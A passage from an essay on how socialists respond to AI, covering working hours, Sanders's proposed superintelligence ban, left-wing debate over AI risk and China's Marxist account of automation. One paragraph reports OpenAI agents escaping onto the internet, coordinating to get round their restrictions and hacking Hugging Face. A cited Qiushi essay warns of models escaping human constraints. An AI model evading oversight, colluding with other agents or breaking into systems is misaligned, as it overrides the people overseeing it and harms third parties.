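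AI could provide that increase in some offices. In a British trial in 2022, before AI could have helped much, 61 companies with about 2,900 workers tried a shorter week on full pay for six months, and 56 of them chose to continue. The companies had volunteered, so they probably expected it to work. A law would also apply to care homes and restaurants, where cutting an hour of work often removes an hour of service.

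In Spain, the labour minister Yolanda Díaz, a long-standing member of the Communist Party, tried to cut the legal maximum working week from 40 hours to 37.5, but parliament rejected her bill by 178 votes to 170 in September 2025. She did secure a rule that has required Spanish employers since 2021 to tell workers' representatives how their algorithms make decisions that affect working conditions. Left-wing members of the European Parliament, including Leïla Chaibi of France, campaigned for a wider law on delivery and taxi apps, which requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a worker. European Union countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it.

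These laws are modest, but they deal directly with the orders people receive at work, which a shareholder in Washington would find hard to supervise.

### Should socialists fear superintelligence?

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a plan to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. The plan would also halt development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking a similar ban worldwide. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

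*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, defines superintelligence very broadly. The definition includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems able to overthrow the government. A strict regulator might decide that some models already on sale meet the first criterion. The ban would certainly cover AGI, so it would outlaw the technology that socialists who hope for full automation are counting on.

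The plan also conflicts with Sanders's fund. AI companies' share prices depend partly on investors' hopes for much more powerful models, so the ban would reduce the $7 trillion. The fund's directors could still support the ban, because their duties include public safety, but the promised payments would shrink. When Sanders and Casar announced the plan, Sanders's Senate office called it "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Any version they introduce in 2026 will expire in January 2027, along with the fund bill.

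The announcement followed an incident at OpenAI. According to the same press release, the public learned in July that more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents had got onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round their restrictions. OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice. The agents had also hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then resigned and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

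Much of the left was unimpressed. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British socialist Richard Seymour argues that people in the industry who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Critics call this "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's 2021 term for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted one of their podcast episodes, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), to Sanders's "descent into doomerism".

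In March, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined Sanders in proposing a halt to new data centres. The technology writer Paris Marx (2026), in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, supports the halt but thinks Sanders has accepted the industry's claims uncritically, while Ocasio-Cortez listens to victims of AI-generated sexual images and to experts. Marx calls chatbots "autocomplete on steroids", a phrase from the writer Ted Chiang, and says their real dangers include addiction, isolation and encouragement of self-harm. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* likewise argues that the financial bubble threatens more jobs than automation does.

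Leigh Phillips (2026), who co-wrote *The People's Republic of Walmart*, replied to the sceptics in a Jacobin article, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*. He accepts that Silicon Valley has oversold many things, including cryptocurrency and the metaverse, but points out that the story of the boy who cried wolf ends with a real wolf. Many people who want stronger precautions do not work for AI companies. He cites Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to banks' systems, and the British government's AI Security Institute. He adds that people can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still accept that it could be far more dangerous than the sceptics admit.

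Phillips's argument is more convincing. The danger can be real even if a chief executive profits from frightening investors, and that motive explains very little about why a central banker or a researcher who has just quit would give a warning. The description of AI as autocomplete is also out of date. Systems that prove theorems and break into other companies' computers are dangerous whether or not they understand what they are doing.

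The sceptics make two points that hold up. The left-wing magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked how AI would cause human extinction. Sanders's office mentions that AI has helped to create new viruses, which is a good reason to fear terrorists who use AI but does less to explain how AI would turn on humanity by itself. Exaggeration can also do harm. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready.

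The sceptics also say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This criticism fits Sanders poorly, because within seven months he proposed to stop new data centres, take half of the AI companies and ban superintelligence, and the first two proposals do not depend on any belief about extinction. The linguist Hagen Blix argues in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* that the whole quarrel misses the point, because the trouble lies in what companies and governments are trying to do with AI, and hardly any problem would be solved if all the hype vanished. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) accepts that the risks are real but reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that controlling them means confronting the industry's concentrated power.

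### How China's Communist Party explains AI

China's leaders describe AI in Marx's vocabulary. In September 2023 the party leader, Xi Jinping, began speaking of "new quality productive forces", meaning advanced technologies such as AI that raise productivity sharply. He told the Politburo in January 2024 that China had to create new relations of production to suit them. This follows Marx's 1859 argument that relations of production can hold back the productive forces. But Xi listed only reforms to research, education, finance and markets, and did not propose taking companies away from their private owners.

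The party justifies private ownership with a theory it adopted in 1987, that China is in the "primary stage of socialism", which it said would last at least a century from the 1950s. According to the theory, China became socialist while it was poor, so it has to use markets and private capital to develop the productive forces that Marx expected capitalism to have built already. Wage labour can therefore continue for decades without contradicting the party's aims.

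Party theorists also have to explain who creates value in a factory full of robots. Cheng Enfu, a prominent Marxist economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, holds that only living labour creates value, but he counts the work of scientists, engineers and managers as well as manual workers. On this view, the value produced in an automated factory can come from the people who design and run it. Including managers is convenient for the Chinese Communist Party, which has admitted business owners since 2002, because part of an owner's income then counts as payment for work.

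In 2019 the party went further and added data to labour, capital and land as things whose owners should be paid according to their contribution. This is hard to reconcile with the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, in which people are rewarded only for their work during the first phase of communism. It is also the opposite of Sanders's view that the data behind AI is common property that companies took without permission.

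### Policy on AI and jobs

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan's target is for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Officials must also assess the risk to employment and steer investment towards uses of AI that create jobs.

Chinese workers have some legal protection against being replaced by AI. In December 2025 the Beijing authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer switched to AI and dismissed him. The company claimed that circumstances had changed enough for it to end his contract lawfully. Labour arbitrators disagreed, reasoning that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, so it could not make the worker bear the consequences and should have tried to retrain or reassign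 him. An American employer could usually dismiss an office worker in the same position without having to make such an argument. But the ruling protects only people who already have a job, and companies can still reduce the labour they employ by not hiring graduates.

China's government has shown little interest in paying people who do not work. In a 2021 speech on "common prosperity", its programme for reducing inequality, Xi Jinping warned against "welfarism" that encourages laziness. A basic income would be hard to reconcile with that warning.

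China also differs from Sanders on what a government needs to own. A state-backed company bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and appointed one of its three directors. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money in a hedge fund, founded DeepSeek. Yet the state has more power over both companies than Sanders's fund would have with half the shares, because the state controls the regulators, the courts and most of the banks.

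In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. That month the government's planning agency also promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life.

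The essay is hard to explain for Western socialists who regard such warnings as advertising, because Qiushi isn't selling AI shares. The Chinese government might have another motive, such as persuading the United States to slow down, but it also has good reasons to downplay the dangers because it is pushing AI into every part of its own economy.

### What does China show about wage labour?

The party says that only a strong state can make AI serve society, by directing investment, disciplining billionaires and protecting workers while the country becomes rich enough for communism. Some businessmen have expected communism to arrive quickly. In 2017 Richard Liu, the founder of the online retailer JD.com, said that his generation would see it, because robots would do the work and the state could share out the wealth.

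Many Marxists outside the party deny that China is on the way to communism. The Hong Kong writer Au Loong-yu calls China's system bureaucratic capitalism, in which officials use the state to enrich themselves as well as to govern. In *The Communist Road to Capitalism* (2021), Ralf Ruckus argues that the party turned China into a capitalist country by the 1990s, partly in response to unrest among workers and peasants. On both accounts, we can learn little about socialism from the state's power over AI companies, because workers have no power over the state.

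Their best evidence is the treatment of workers who organise. China allows only one trade union federation, which the party controls. When workers at Jasic, a welding equipment maker in Shenzhen, tried to form their own union branch in 2018, the company dismissed several of them and police detained many of their supporters, including students who had studied Marxism at leading Chinese universities.

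Automation has not reduced Chinese employees' working hours. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. Between 2016 and 2023 its output per worker grew by about half, while the average week of people employed by businesses rose from about 46 hours to 49, according to official figures. Workers did gain higher pay, and the Communist Party can reply that China is still much poorer than the United States. But the party's theory doesn't specify a date or level of wealth at which hours should begin to fall, and workers who want shorter hours sooner have no independent union to demand them.
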